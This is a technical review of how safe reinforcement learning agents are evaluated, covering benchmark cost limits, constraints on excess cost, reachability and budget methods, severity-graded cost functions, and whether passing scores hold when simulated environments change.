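All six agents would pass under a cost limit of 25, but it is hard to tell from the score which kind of failure to expect. On SwimmerVelocity, TRPO-Lagrangian broke the speed limit in two episodes out of three, but only for a few steps each time. On CarCircle2, where a wheeled robot must circle inside a boundary, it broke the rule in fewer than one episode in five, but the average cost of those episodes was about 95, almost four times the cost limit. The two agents resemble agents A and B from the earlier comparison but are less extreme.

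The 67% is an average over five very different policies. The standard deviation of the safety probability between runs was 0.42, which is close to the maximum possible for a mean of 0.33, so some policies must have broken the speed limit in nearly every episode and others in few or none.

These agents trained with a target of zero, so agents that train with a limit of 25 would probably do worse on the same measures. Wagner and colleagues also tried a target of 15. On the velocity tasks and CarCircle2, the older algorithms used up the extra allowance but gained little reward. On the harder tasks, they gained modest reward and had clearly more violations.

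SB-TRPO balances reward and cost at every update. It first estimates the largest cost reduction that one small update could achieve, then requires 75% of that reduction and raises reward as far as this requirement allows. CPO uses the whole update to reduce cost whenever the agent is over the limit, which is most of the time when the limit is zero. On CarCircle2, both algorithms completed 99% of episodes without a violation, but SB-TRPO earned a reward of 7.5 and CPO less than 1.

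Wagner and colleagues prove that an idealised version of this update converges to zero cost if a zero-cost policy exists and the environment has finitely many states and actions. The practical version relies on estimated gradients and did not reach zero cost on the harder tasks. On PointGoal2, 68% of its episodes had no violations. The highest share on that task was 88%, from a variant of CPO that earned a negative reward. Wagner and colleagues recommend combining their algorithm with other safeguards when it controls a real system.

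### A constraint on the excess in each episode

Researchers have also designed algorithms that control high-cost episodes directly. WCSAC (2021) limits the CVaR of future cost. Sauté RL (2022) is designed to satisfy the constraint almost surely. It adds the remaining budget to the agent's observations and penalises the agent once the budget is used up.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, build on the idea of tracking the budget, and their evaluation gives the most detailed picture of what happens above the limit. Their constraint applies to the excess over a budget b:

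E[max(0, C − b)] ≤ 0

For the robot whose five episodes cost 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 under a limit of 25, the excesses are 0, 0, 0, 5 and 15. The average cost of 20 satisfies the expected-cost constraint, but the average excess of 4 violates the new constraint. Episodes below the limit cannot offset those above it, because an excess is never negative. The average excess can therefore be zero only if episodes stay within the limit with probability one. In practice, the algorithm allows a small tolerance.

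The algorithm, UCP, keeps a running total that starts at −b, where b is the budget, and rises with every cost. The agent observes this total, so it can learn to take a short cut through a hazard zone when most of the budget is left and a detour when little is left. The algorithm also learns a distribution of future returns and costs, because the mean alone would not show how likely the agent is to exceed the budget by a large amount. During training it draws a new budget for each episode, so the user can choose a budget for the finished agent without retraining it.

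The running total is undiscounted, like the cost in benchmark scores. A discounted version would have to divide the total by γ at every step, which inflates early costs. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 10 at the start of an episode would count as about 1,500 after 500 steps. Moghimi and Ávila Pires tried such a version, and it performed substantially worse than all the others.

To find out which features matter, five variants were trained on CarGoal1, a version of the task in which a wheeled robot moves among hazards. For each of five training runs, 1,000 episodes were run, compared with the 60 used for a DSRL score under one limit. The cost budget was 25. The last column of the table multiplies the share of episodes over budget by the average amount by which those episodes exceeded it.

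| Constraint in training | Running total | Budget in training | Return | Normalised cost | Episodes over budget | Average cost of those episodes | Average excess over all episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| average cost | no | 25 | 36.7 | 0.77 | 29.2% | 48.1 | 6.7 |
| average cost | yes | 25 | 36.8 | 0.84 | 32.6% | 53.6 | 9.3 |
| average cost | yes | varied | 34.0 | 0.98 | 36.4% | 46.0 | 7.6 |
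| excess | yes | 25 | 30.1 | 0.12 | 0.7% | 33.3 | 0.06 |
| excess | yes | varied (UCP) | 33.3 | 0.44 | 9.4% | 31.4 | 0.6 |

All five variants pass the below-one criterion. The three with an average-cost constraint went over budget in roughly a third of their episodes, and those episodes cost about twice the budget. That share is well below the 77% maximum that Markov's inequality gives for a score of 0.77, but over-budget episodes are still common.

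The score also ranks two of the agents misleadingly. The agent at 0.84 has a better score than the one at 0.98 but a larger average excess, because its high-cost episodes have higher costs. If harm begins only above a cost of 25, the agent at 0.98 does less harm.

Constraining the excess reduced the share of episodes over budget from 32.6% to 0.7% with a fixed budget, and from 36.4% to 9.4% with varied budgets. At a rate of 0.7%, the usual sample of 60 episodes would contain no episode over budget about 66% of the time.

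The return fell by 18% with a fixed budget and by 2% with varied ones. Moghimi and Ávila Pires prefer the second agent for this reason, although it goes over budget 13 times as often. A user who needs every episode to stay within 25 would choose the first agent, or might give the second a budget below 25 to leave a margin.

They also report that UCP matched or beat the older algorithms on all 22 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, judged by the benchmark's usual rule of an average cost below 25. On CarGoal1, the best earlier method that met the limit had a return of 29.1. The plain variant in the first row of the table had a return of 36.7 without the stricter constraint, so most of the gain on this task must come from other parts of the design, such as the learned distribution of returns. The stricter constraint did help at a budget of zero, where UCP had a high return and a cost near zero.

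### States from which the agent can still avoid every violation

FISOR, the algorithm in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, aims to satisfy a constraint that allows no cost. It is meant to keep the agent out of unsafe states and out of states that inevitably lead to them.

It starts from a violation function h, which is zero or negative in a safe state and positive in an unsafe one. Keswani and colleagues, whose algorithm FOCAL uses the same construction, set h to −1 for a state with no cost and to 25 for a state with a cost. The function describes only the present moment, so a robot moving fast towards a hazard zone just ahead counts as safe even if it can no longer stop in time.

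A second function, V, therefore looks ahead:

V(s) = the lowest value, over all policies, of the largest h from state s onwards

A state s is feasible, meaning that at least one policy can avoid every future violation, exactly when V(s) is zero or less. Control theorists call this approach Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. V uses the largest violation, whereas an expected-cost constraint uses the sum, so safe steps cannot offset an unsafe one. It also means that V is the same for one unsafe step as for a hundred if h has the same value in all of them.

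FISOR has to estimate V from recorded data. It learns a value for each state and action by fitting:

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{h(s), V(s′)}

Here s′ is the next state. When γ is close to 1, the right-hand side is almost equal to the larger of the current violation and the worst one still to come. V(s′) should be the lowest Q over all actions, but the data contain only some actions, and estimates for the others would be unreliable. So FISOR uses a form of regression that pulls V(s′) towards the lowest values among the recorded actions.

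FISOR then trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving some more weight than others. In a feasible state, actions with a positive Q get no weight, and the rest get more weight the higher their expected reward. In an infeasible state, the weights don't depend on reward, and the actions that most reduce the worst future violation get the most weight. The policy is a diffusion model, which generates an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. At each step, FISOR generates 16 candidate actions and carries out the one with the lowest Q.

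In one test of which parts of the algorithm matter, Zheng and colleagues replaced V with the ordinary estimate of future cost and treated a state as feasible if that estimate was practically zero. A cost estimate cannot be negative, so small errors make many safe states look slightly unsafe. The reward fell on all eight BulletSafetyGym tasks, in one case from 0.73 to −0.33, and on two of them the cost rose above the limit. The value of −1 that V assigns to safe states avoids this problem by leaving a margin for error.

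In another test, the policy was trained without infeasible states. The normalised cost then exceeded 1 on five of six tasks with a wheeled robot, and on CarButton1 it rose from 0.26 to 4.61. The separate objective for infeasible states is clearly important. The result also implies that the robot is in such states fairly often, either from the start of an episode or because it entered them by mistake, since the change would otherwise have made little difference.

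### Strict training and average scores

Zheng and colleagues aim for zero violations, but they evaluate FISOR with DSRL's normalised cost, averaged over 20 episodes for each of three training runs. Keswani and colleagues evaluate FOCAL the same way. They explain that the benchmark constrains average episodic cost, so their results show safety under that protocol, not "state-wise constraint satisfaction".

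An average cost can still disprove the claim that an agent is never unsafe, because an average above zero means at least one step was unsafe. In the results of Keswani and colleagues, FISOR has a printed score of 0.00 on 7 of 26 tasks and FOCAL on 10. Each algorithm broke the state-wise constraint on all of its remaining tasks. On CarGoal1, FISOR's score of 0.83 with a cost limit of 10 means that the robot averaged 8.3 unsafe steps per episode.

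A score of 0.00 is good evidence, but not proof, that an agent avoids unsafe steps. With a limit of 10 and rounding to two decimals, an agent can take up to two unsafe steps in 60 episodes and still score 0.00. Even 60 episodes with no unsafe steps cannot rule out rare violations.

The results fall short of the aim partly because the algorithm relies on learned estimates. If the estimated Q of a dangerous action is slightly below zero, the algorithm treats the action as safe. Keswani and colleagues note that FOCAL's final check, which discards candidate actions with a positive Q, works only if at least one candidate is safe and the network classifies it as safe. They conclude that the check reduces violations but doesn't eliminate them.

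Neither paper's main table gives the share of episodes with a violation, so readers cannot tell whether FISOR's 8.3 unsafe steps on CarGoal1 come from a brief violation in most episodes or a long one in a few. Wagner and colleagues' measurements suggest that both patterns are common.

### The price in reward

Strict methods can give up a lot of reward. On SwimmerVelocity, FISOR has a cost of 0.00 and a normalised reward of −0.04, so its return was slightly below the lowest reference return. On HopperVelocity, its normalised reward is 0.14.

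It is harder to say how much of this loss is unavoidable. On HopperVelocity, FOCAL earned a reward of 0.83 with a cost of 0.00, under the same limit and from the same kind of data, so FISOR's low reward there is due to the algorithm rather than the safety requirement. The cause may be that FISOR always takes the candidate action with the lowest Q, while FOCAL takes the one with the most reward among those it estimates to be safe. On SwimmerVelocity, however, FOCAL earned only 0.13, and LSPC earned 0.62 with a normalised cost of 0.62. No algorithm in that comparison earned a high reward there without violations, so it is unclear whether one could.

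A target of zero also creates a problem for Lagrangian methods, because the average cost can never be below zero and so the penalty can rise during training but never fall. Wagner and colleagues point out that the result then depends heavily on the initial penalty, and that an agent that starts with too large a penalty may always remain too cautious. CPO has no such penalty but had similar trouble, with a negative reward on five of the seven tasks. In videos of the CarGoal2 task, its robot stayed away from the area with the goal and the hazards.

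FAC earned about a third less than PPO-Lagrangian on Car-Goal, but on three tasks in which simulated robots must keep to a speed limit, it had the highest average return of the four algorithms and stayed within the limit on average. Ma and colleagues also offer a proof that, under strong assumptions about convexity, the best policy under their per-state constraint earns at least as much reward as the best policy under the expected-cost constraint. They also prove that, if every starting state is feasible, any policy that satisfies the per-state constraint satisfies the expected-cost one too, which means the best policy under the per-state constraint cannot earn more than the best under the expected-cost constraint. When both proofs apply, the two policies therefore earn the same reward.

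Where strict training produced more reward in these experiments, it probably did so by making learning easier or more stable. This is a good practical reason to use it, but strict training may not increase reward on the next task.

### Budgets instead of hard constraints

Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, accept the idea of separating safe actions from unsafe ones before considering reward, but they apply it to a cost budget. They object that most earlier reachability methods handle only hard constraints, whereas the standard problem in constrained reinforcement learning limits total cost. They do not claim that hard constraints are wrong where a single violation would be a disaster.

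A budget has an advantage when the environment is unpredictable. A hard constraint can be met only from feasible starting states, so if the simulator sometimes places the robot so close to a moving obstacle that a collision is inevitable, no policy can satisfy it in every episode. Brahmanage and Kumar's method requires only that the lowest achievable cost, averaged over starting states, be within the limit.

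Their algorithm, BCRL, first ignores reward and estimates the lowest expected future cost from each state, V(s), and after each action, Q(s, a). These functions resemble FISOR's but add up costs where FISOR's take the largest violation. With a remaining budget δ, the agent may choose any action for which:

Q(s, a) ≤ δ

It then learns to earn as much reward as possible from the actions that remain. If nothing is left to chance, the budget simply shrinks by each cost, with an adjustment for discounting. In a random environment this is not enough, because bad luck can leave the agent in a state where even the most cautious policy would exceed what is left. BCRL therefore updates the budget as follows, where δ′ is the new budget and s′ the next state:

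δ′ = V(s′) + (δ − Q(s, a)) / γ

Suppose the robot has a budget of 20 and chooses an action with a Q of 12, so it has 8 to spare. The action incurs no immediate cost. It has a 72% chance of leading to a state where the lowest expected future cost is 5, and a 28% chance of leading to one where it is 30. Without discounting, the new budget is 5 + 8 = 13 in the first case and 30 + 8 = 38 in the second. The average is still 0.72 × 13 + 0.28 × 38 = 20.

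After bad luck, the robot's budget rises to nearly twice the original limit. Likewise, an episode with a difficult starting layout begins with a larger budget than one with an easy layout. These adjustments let Brahmanage and Kumar prove that the expected discounted cost stays within the limit if the estimates are exact, without the additional Tε in the bound for CAPS. However, the guarantee applies only to the average, so it permits what Ma and colleagues objected to, an agent that can be unsafe from some states because it is very safe from others.

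BCRL does well by the benchmark's standard. Brahmanage and Kumar evaluated it on all 38 DSRL tasks, with three training runs and three cost limits each. On the driving tasks, it had an average reward of 0.69 and a normalised cost of 0.81, compared with 0.38 and 0.54 for CAPS. Its reward was 0.49 on SwimmerVelocity and 0.66 on HopperVelocity, far higher than FISOR's, but DSRL's cost limits are also more generous than those in FISOR's evaluation. Its normalised cost on SwimmerVelocity was 0.99. The table doesn't include the share of episodes over the limit, but the experiments on Car-Goal and CarGoal1 suggest it could be a third or more for an agent this close to the limit.

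Brahmanage and Kumar also trained agents on records of ship traffic in the Singapore Strait, a crowded waterway where agents cannot learn by trial and error. The rate of close-quarters encounters with other ships was 0.3 for the recorded human voyages and 0.23 for an agent trained with CAPS. If a close encounter counted as a violation, a hard constraint would rule out the normal practice of experienced crews, and it might be impossible to satisfy in such dense traffic. A budget could require an agent to have no more close encounters than the crews do, but it would not ensure that any particular voyage had none.

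## Measurements of severity: what the cost signal records about each violation

Many cost functions in constrained reinforcement learning record that the agent broke a rule in a given step, but not how badly. The normalised cost only adds up these records, so it reflects the severity of a violation only if the designer built severity into the cost function.

### What earns a cost

Ji and colleagues list the features of Safety-Gymnasium that can give an agent a cost. If each unsafe step costs 1, as in Safety Gym, the cost leaves out a good deal about each event:

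| Feature | What earns the cost | What a cost of 1 leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | entering a risky area | how far in the robot goes |
| Pillar | touching a large cylindrical obstacle | the force of the contact |
| Vase | touching or moving a fragile object | whether the object breaks |
| Gremlin | touching a moving object | the speed of the impact |
| Boundary wall | crossing from the safe area to the outside | how far outside the robot goes |
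| Speed limit | moving faster than the limit | by how much |

In the driving simulator MetaDrive, a car incurs cost for leaving the road or for crashing, and a scraped bumper and a head-on collision both count as crashes.

The cost signal omits some events. According to the Safety-Gymnasium documentation, the first level of the goal task contains a vase that does not count towards the cost. A robot on PointGoal1 could therefore knock the vase over in every episode and still have a normalised cost of 0.00, if it kept out of the hazard zones.

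The way programmers write cost functions can make it easy to overlook missing information about severity. The *Cost Function* page in the documentation for MASA, a software library, describes a cost function as a rule that turns a set of labels on the current state into a number. If the only label is "contact", a light touch and a hard blow get the same number. To distinguish them, a designer has to add a label such as "hard contact", which requires measuring force in the simulator and deciding how much force counts as "hard".

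### Binary and graded costs

A binary cost is a fixed amount for any breach, while a graded cost grows with the size of the breach. The CRAX benchmark uses both. Tomilin and colleagues define five types of constraint:

| Constraint | Cost in one step | Does it grow with the breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, solid obstacle | fixed amount on contact | no |
| Hazard, round zone | w × max(0, 1 − d/r) | yes, with depth |
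| Hazard, square zone | fixed amount anywhere inside | no |
| Velocity | w if v > v_max | not by default |
| Height | w × max(0, h − h_max) / δ | yes, with excess height |
| Contact | fixed amount for each restricted foot on the floor | only with the number of feet |
| Boundary | fixed amount outside | no |

Here w is a weight, d is the robot's distance from the centre of a round zone and r is the zone's radius. v is the robot's speed, h is its height, and δ sets the scale of the height cost. CRAX also has an optional graded version of the velocity cost, w × max(0, v − v_max).

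At the hardest level of the goal task, the arena contains both round and square zones. With a weight of 1, a robot 5% of the way into a round zone incurs a cost of 0.05 per step, while a robot just inside the edge of a square zone incurs a cost of 1 per step. Neither zone represents any particular harm, so the difference in cost doesn't reflect a difference in danger.

In the Pathway task, a walking robot should keep its feet out of hazard zones along its route. The cost of a step in a zone is proportional to the square of the depth, so with a weight of 1 it is 0.01 at a depth of 10%, 0.25 at 50%, and 1 at the centre. Squaring makes the cost of shallow steps very low. A robot with a foot 10% of the way into a zone at each of 1,000 steps would have a total cost of 10, compared with 1,000 under a binary cost.

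Graded costs can therefore make a familiar limit much more lenient. Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe when its episodic cost is below 25, whatever the task. Pathway and the Height task, where a humanoid must stay under a low ceiling, both have graded costs, and at their easiest level even unconstrained PPO ended within the limit. The grading may not be the only reason, because the zones may be sparse and the ceiling high enough that ordinary movement rarely breaks the rule. Since an agent that ignores safety can pass both tasks at this level, a pass there is not evidence that a constrained algorithm reduced cost.

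Falling over can lower a robot's total cost. In CRAX, an episode ends when a robot that can lose its balance leaves a healthy range of height or angle, so no further cost accumulates. A walker that incurs a cost of 0.05 per step reaches 50 over 1,000 steps and fails. If it falls at step 200, its total is only 10 and it passes. Pathway adds a cost for falling, which would have to be at least 15 in this example to stop the fallen robot from passing. The lost reward also discourages falls, but it doesn't affect the safety verdict.

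### A graze and a collision

Binary costs can make an agent that hits a fragile object hard appear ten times safer than one that grazes the edge of a hazard zone. Suppose the cost limit is 25 and the first agent stays out of the hazard zones, but its contact with the object lasts 2 steps. Its normalised cost is 2/25 = 0.08. If the second agent grazes the zone for 20 steps per episode, its normalised cost is 20/25 = 0.80. Both values are below one, so both agents pass.

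If a graze does little harm and the collision breaks something valuable, this ranking is the wrong way round. The designer can correct it by giving each step of a collision a higher cost than a step in the zone:

| Cost of a collision step | Grazing agent | Colliding agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.08 | both pass, colliding agent looks safer |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | both pass, colliding agent looks safer |
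| 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | both pass, tie |
| 12 | 0.80 | 0.96 | both pass, grazing agent looks safer |
| 50 | 0.80 | 4.00 | only the grazing agent passes |

A graded cost for the zone could also reverse the ranking. At a depth of 5%, the 20 grazing steps would cost 1 in total, less than the 2 steps of collision, even if collisions had no higher weight.

The agents behave identically in every row of the table, so the designer has to know what the events stand for to choose a row. Suppose each step in the zone causes a penny's worth of wear. If the object is a plastic cup worth 10 pence, its loss comes to 5 pence for each of the two steps, and the second row is right. If it is a vase worth £1, the last row is right. If a person is injured, the designer can't choose a row from prices and has to make a judgement about harm that no measurement in the simulator can supply.

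Charging by the step also makes a long, gentle contact cost more than a short, violent one. Suppose a vase breaks at a force of 100 newtons. One robot hits it with 500 newtons for 2 steps and another leans on it with 5 newtons for 200 steps. Their binary costs are 2 and 200. Adding up the force instead gives 1,000 for both, which is still misleading because only the first robot breaks the vase. A graded cost that starts at the breaking point works better:

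cost of a step = max(0, force − 100) / 100

The hard hit now has a cost of 4 + 4 = 8 and the lean has a cost of 0. This formula requires the vase's breaking point. An engineer can measure that for a real vase, but Safety-Gymnasium's vases have no published breaking point to use.

### Measuring force in a simulated walker

Some recent research does put physical forces into the cost. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated people with up to 90 muscles to walk. Their cost includes the force of each foot on the ground, measured in body weights, and the torque from a joint that presses against the end of its range. Each cost grows with the excess over a threshold:

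| Quantity | Threshold | Value that costs 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ground force | 1.3 body weights | 1.5 body weights |
| Knee torque | 80 newton-metres | 96 newton-metres |
| Hip torque | 10 newton-metres | 12 newton-metres |
| Share of muscles active | 33% | 53% |

The algorithm adds these costs together, so the formula contains implicit severity weights. Landing at 1.5 body weights adds the same cost as using 53% of the muscles. Milosevic and colleagues mean the two to be equally bad only as signs of an unnatural gait. They searched for the thresholds that gave the closest match with human walking, regardless of what would injure a person. Walking too slowly also counts as a violation.

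For selected walkers, their report plots the ground force and the torque in the lower back over time, with histograms, against the limits. A benchmark could publish similar plots to show severity. Readers could then see how hard the worst landing was, which an average cannot show. In one of their tests, a walker's mean violation was 0.08 per step, which could mean a slight excess at every step or an excess of 0.8 at one step in ten.

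### How long a violation lasts

Eckel, Zhang and Boedecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object that the expected cost does not distinguish how costs accrue, so a few severe events can count the same as many mild ones. They propose the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), which they use to assess safety during training. For each episode, the evaluator finds the longest unbroken run of steps with a cost, then averages these lengths over episodes:

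EMCC = E[longest run of consecutive steps with a positive cost]

An agent that enters a hazard zone 20 times for one step each has the same cost, 20, as an agent that stays there for 20 steps in a row, but its longest run is 1 step rather than 20. If the zone is hot and the first agent can cool down between visits, the second is in more danger. EMCC reflects this difference, but the normalised cost does not.

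However, EMCC measures how long a violation lasts, not its force or the damage it does. The agent that hits the fragile object for 2 steps has an EMCC of 2, while the agent that grazes the zone has an EMCC of 20 if its 20 steps are consecutive. EMCC therefore ranks the two agents in the same order as the binary cost does. The leaning robot would also score worse, at 200, than the robot that breaks the vase, at 2.

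The measure is also sensitive to short interruptions. If a robot alternates between two steps in a hot zone and one step outside for 1,000 steps, its longest run is only 2, although it spends about two thirds of the episode in the zone. One step outside would hardly cool it. A designer could instead track the robot's temperature, which rises inside the zone and falls outside, and assign a cost when it overheats.

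Because EMCC is an average over episodes, it can hide a rare long violation. Agent A from the earlier comparison, with 24 unsafe steps in every episode, has an EMCC of 24 if those steps are consecutive. Agent B, with 1,000 unsafe steps in one episode out of 100, has an EMCC of only 10. The longest run of unsafe steps in the worst episode would reveal B's failure if the test included such an episode.

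### How much cost has built up

The violation-depth profile of Milosevic and colleagues also adds detail to the total cost by showing how much an agent has accumulated at different times. "Depth" here means accumulated cost, so a depth of 50 can come from 50 minor violations or, if the cost function weights violations by severity, from a single severe one.

They developed the profile to explain when their training method agrees with an ordinary limit on total cost. The method treats each violation as a chance that the agent's run ends. A step with cost c has the continuation probability:

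α = exp(−λc)

where λ sets how heavily violations count. The simulated robot does not actually stop, but the training objective multiplies the reward at each step by the continuation probabilities of all the steps so far. With λ = 0.9, the highest value in their main Safety-Gymnasium experiments, one step with a cost of 1 reduces the weight of all later reward to 41%. After ten such steps the weight is about 0.01%.

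Discounting has a similar interpretation. A discount factor γ is equivalent to picking a random time, with a chance of 1 − γ of stopping at each step. Let G be the cost accumulated by that time. The two approaches then use different summaries of G:

discounted cost = E[G]

survival probability = E[exp(−λG)]

The violation-depth profile at depth b is the expected discounted number of steps at which the accumulated cost is at least b. Multiplied by 1 − γ, it equals the probability that G is at least b. The area under the resulting curve is the discounted cost, which weights all depths equally. The survival probability depends mostly on the shallow end of the curve.

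With λ = 0.1, a policy whose G is always 10 has a survival probability of exp(−1), about 37%. A policy whose G is 0 with a probability of 37% and 1,000 otherwise has about the same survival probability, but its average cost is about 630, compared with 10 for the first. Milosevic and colleagues prove more generally that the survival probability can stay fixed while the discounted cost grows without bound.

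Survival is a more natural measure than total cost when the first hard contact does all the harm, but total cost is better when harm accumulates at each step.

The two agree when the profile has a particular shape, an exponential curve that starts at 1/(1 − γ), or 100 for γ = 0.99. The discounted cost then equals the scale τ of the curve, and a limit on one quantity translates exactly into a limit on the other. To see how close real tasks come to this shape, Milosevic and colleagues fitted curves to the behaviour of agents that had trained without constraints. They separately trained agents with two survival-based algorithms, VT-MPO and AS-SAC, for a million steps and compared their costs with the usual limit of 25:

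| Task | Fitted starting value | Fitted scale τ | Discounted cost | Normalised cost of VT-MPO and AS-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 80.8 | 96.5 | 80.1 | 0.06 and 0.01 |
| Ant | 76.9 | 51.6 | 38.4 | 0.05 and 0.02 |
| Hopper | 62.5 | 72.4 | 36.7 | 0.01 and 0.14 |
| CarButton | 20.8 | 37.7 | 10.6 | 12.1 and 12.4 |

All four curves are close to exponential, but CarButton's starts at about a fifth of the required value. Its fitted scale is more than three times the discounted cost, whereas on HalfCheetah the two differ by about 20%. On CarButton, the survival probability is therefore a poor substitute for the additive cost, and both survival-based agents ended with costs about twelve times the limit. The paper classes Hopper as a match in a table but as a mismatch in its discussion.

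Raising λ, the weight on violations, did not reliably reduce them. On CarButton, AS-SAC with a fixed λ of 0.005 had an average cost of 232 and a reward of 11.3. With λ = 0.1, both cost and reward fell to zero. Higher values of λ brought the cost back above 130 without any useful reward.

The profile does not fully explain these results, because none of the algorithms in the comparison met the limit on CarButton within a million steps, including those that constrain additive cost. CPO came much closer, with a cost of 41, but its reward was below zero. AS-SAC reduced its cost to 4 after three million steps, also with a negative reward. A mismatch in the profile also does not mean that a survival method must fail. On PointGoal, where the profile was inconclusive because the unconstrained agent seldom broke a rule, AS-SAC reached an average cost of 23.3 and a good reward after three million steps.

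### Writing severity into the cost function

Defenders of the below-one criterion can reply that the criterion is not at fault, because the formal model lets the cost of a step be any non-negative number. A designer can therefore assign a higher cost to a hard collision than to a graze without changing the algorithm, the limit or the pass mark. CRAX's graded costs show that this is practical. Grading also has the advantage of putting the designer's view of harm in a formula that others can criticise. If one unit of cost stands for one pound of expected damage, a normalised cost below one means that the average damage per episode is under budget, which might be exactly what a warehouse owner wants to know.

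The reply works well for harms that people are willing to exchange for one another. It is less convincing for grave harms, because a sum always lets the agent exchange them. If a grave breach has a cost of W, Markov's inequality caps the share p of episodes in which an agent within the limit can have one:

p ≤ κ / W

With a limit of 25, a weight of 50 allows a grave breach in up to half of all episodes, and a weight of 1,000 allows one in 40. To keep grave breaches below one in 100,000 episodes, the weight would have to be more than 2.5 million. At that weight, a single grave breach in 60 test episodes gives a normalised cost of at least 1,667, while a sample without one gives no sign of the danger. This is the same sampling problem described earlier for rare, high-cost episodes.

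The allowance for grave breaches also grows when the agent commits fewer minor ones. If an agent at the limit reduces its grazes by 20 per episode, its cost falls by 20 units per episode. With a weight of 1,000 for a grave breach, it can then commit one more every 50 episodes and still have the same score. Wagner and colleagues reject this kind of trade-off when they rule out a positive limit for collisions near people.

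Severity weights also bring back the difficulty that Ray and colleagues saw in reward penalties. A designer who combines several harms in one cost again has to set an exchange rate, in this case how many grazes count as much as one collision.

Separate limits avoid some of these exchanges. In Ji and colleagues' definition, a constrained Markov decision process can have several cost functions, each with its own limit. A designer could allow an average of 25 steps in hazard zones and no collisions. The grazing agent would pass both tests, and the colliding agent would fail the second however few steps it spent in the zones. (With a limit of zero, the pass mark has to be "at most 1", as explained earlier.) Exchanges within each category remain possible. A collision limit of 2 would allow either two light bumps or one hard blow lasting two steps, unless the cost were graded by force.

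More limits also complicate training and reporting. An algorithm with a separate penalty for each limit has to adjust all the penalties at once, and a table needs a column for each limit. Milosevic and colleagues present it as an advantage that their method needs only one multiplier however many kinds of violation there are, but this means that all violations go into a single sum.

To measure irreversible harm, a cost signal needs some memory as well as a weight. Suppose each step in which a vase is broken adds 1 to the cost. In a 1,000-step episode, a robot that breaks the vase at step 100 accumulates a cost of about 900, while one that breaks it at step 900 accumulates about 100, though the damage is the same. Adding a single cost when the vase breaks is fairer, but requires a record that the vase was whole one step earlier. In MASA, cost functions depend only on the current labels, while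 the constraints built on them can keep counters and other records of earlier steps. A programmer could therefore put the history into the labels or leave it to the constraint. The constraint can also report figures for single steps and whole episodes, so a benchmark could list broken objects or the hardest impact next to the normalised cost without retraining any agent.

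## Tests under changed conditions: whether a pass holds outside the evaluated task

Evaluators usually test an agent in the simulator where it trained or, in the offline case, where its data came from. The test layouts may be new, but they come from the same generator, and the floor, sensors, cost function and episode length stay the same. A normalised cost below one shows that the agent passes under those conditions. If one of them changes, the same policy can have a different average cost.

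### One policy, two environments

The probability of a particular episode is a product of many factors:

P(episode) = P(start state) × π(first action) × P(second state) × π(second action) × …

The expected cost is the cost of each possible episode multiplied by this probability, summed over all episodes. The policy determines only the factors marked π, and the environment determines the rest.

Suppose a robot drives at 2 metres per second and begins to brake 1.5 metres before the edge of a hazard zone. At speed v and deceleration a, its stopping distance is v²/(2a). On a rough floor it decelerates at 2 metres per second squared and stops after 1 metre, outside the zone. On a polished floor it decelerates half as fast, needs 2 metres, and slides half a metre into the zone. If this happens four times per episode and the robot needs 10 steps to get out each time, its average cost rises from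 0 to 40. With a limit of 25, its normalised cost is then 1.6.

A bad sensor could cause a similar failure on the rough floor. If the distance readings are 0.6 metres too high, the robot brakes only 0.9 metres from the zone and overshoots the edge.

The starting states matter in the same way. Agent B from the earlier comparison failed only when it started between two hazard zones, which happened in 1% of layouts, and its normalised cost was 0.40. In a building where 5% of starting positions are between two hazard zones, its average cost would be 50 and its normalised cost 2.0.

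An agent can pass under one cost function and fail under another while moving in exactly the same way. In the velocity task of the CRAX benchmark, the speed limit for the four-legged Ant robot is 2.62 metres per second at the easiest level and 1.31 at the hardest. An Ant that walks at a steady 2 metres per second never exceeds the first limit but exceeds the second at every time step.

Episode length matters because the cost limit applies to the total cost of an episode. An agent that incurs a cost of 0.02 per step has a total of 20 after 1,000 steps and 40 after 2,000. An episode can also end just before a violation. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in recorded robot data. Operators stop a robot when it is about to hit an obstacle, so the last recorded state counts as safe, although the robot's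 momentum would have caused a collision moments later. A test that stopped at the same point would also record no cost.

### Benchmarks that train a new agent for each condition

Liu and colleagues, who designed DSRL, set out four levels of evaluation: safety compliance, reward, generalisation to unfamiliar conditions, and resistance to misleading data. DSRL mainly covers the first two. For the other two, they supply filters that modify the recorded data.

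One filter thins out the data, another removes episodes within a chosen range of reward and cost, and a third creates outliers by relabelling up to 10% of the high-cost episodes as low-cost ones with high reward. Most algorithms had lower costs when trained on more data. With more outliers, CPQ lost much of its reward on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks and its cost rose sharply.

These results are useful to a developer with poor data. However, the filters change only the training data, and the agent is still tested in the same simulator. An algorithm could cope with every filtered dataset and still produce a robot that slides on a polished floor. Liu and colleagues leave tests of changed environments and adversarial attacks to future work.

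The closest they come to comparing environments is with the Circle tasks, in which a robot earns reward for circling but must stay inside a boundary. Both BulletSafetyGym and Safety-Gymnasium have such tasks, and Liu and colleagues describe the definitions as almost identical. These are the normalised costs for the wheeled robot:

| Algorithm | BulletSafetyGym CarCircle | Safety-Gymnasium CarCircle1 | Safety-Gymnasium CarCircle2 |
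|---|---|---|---|
| BC-All | 3.74 | 4.39 | 6.44 |
| BC-Safe | 0.84 | 1.38 | 3.38 |
| CDT | 0.95 | 1.73 | 2.53 |
| BCQ-Lag | 1.89 | 5.25 | 6.58 |
| BEAR-Lag | 2.18 | 5.46 | 6.82 |
| CPQ | 0.33 | 2.29 | 2.69 |
| COptiDICE | 3.14 | 5.72 | 7.99 |

Three algorithms pass in BulletSafetyGym and none in Safety-Gymnasium, although the cost limits in BulletSafetyGym are half those in Safety-Gymnasium. Across the four Circle tasks in each simulator, 9 of 28 scores pass in BulletSafetyGym and 4 of 28 in Safety-Gymnasium.

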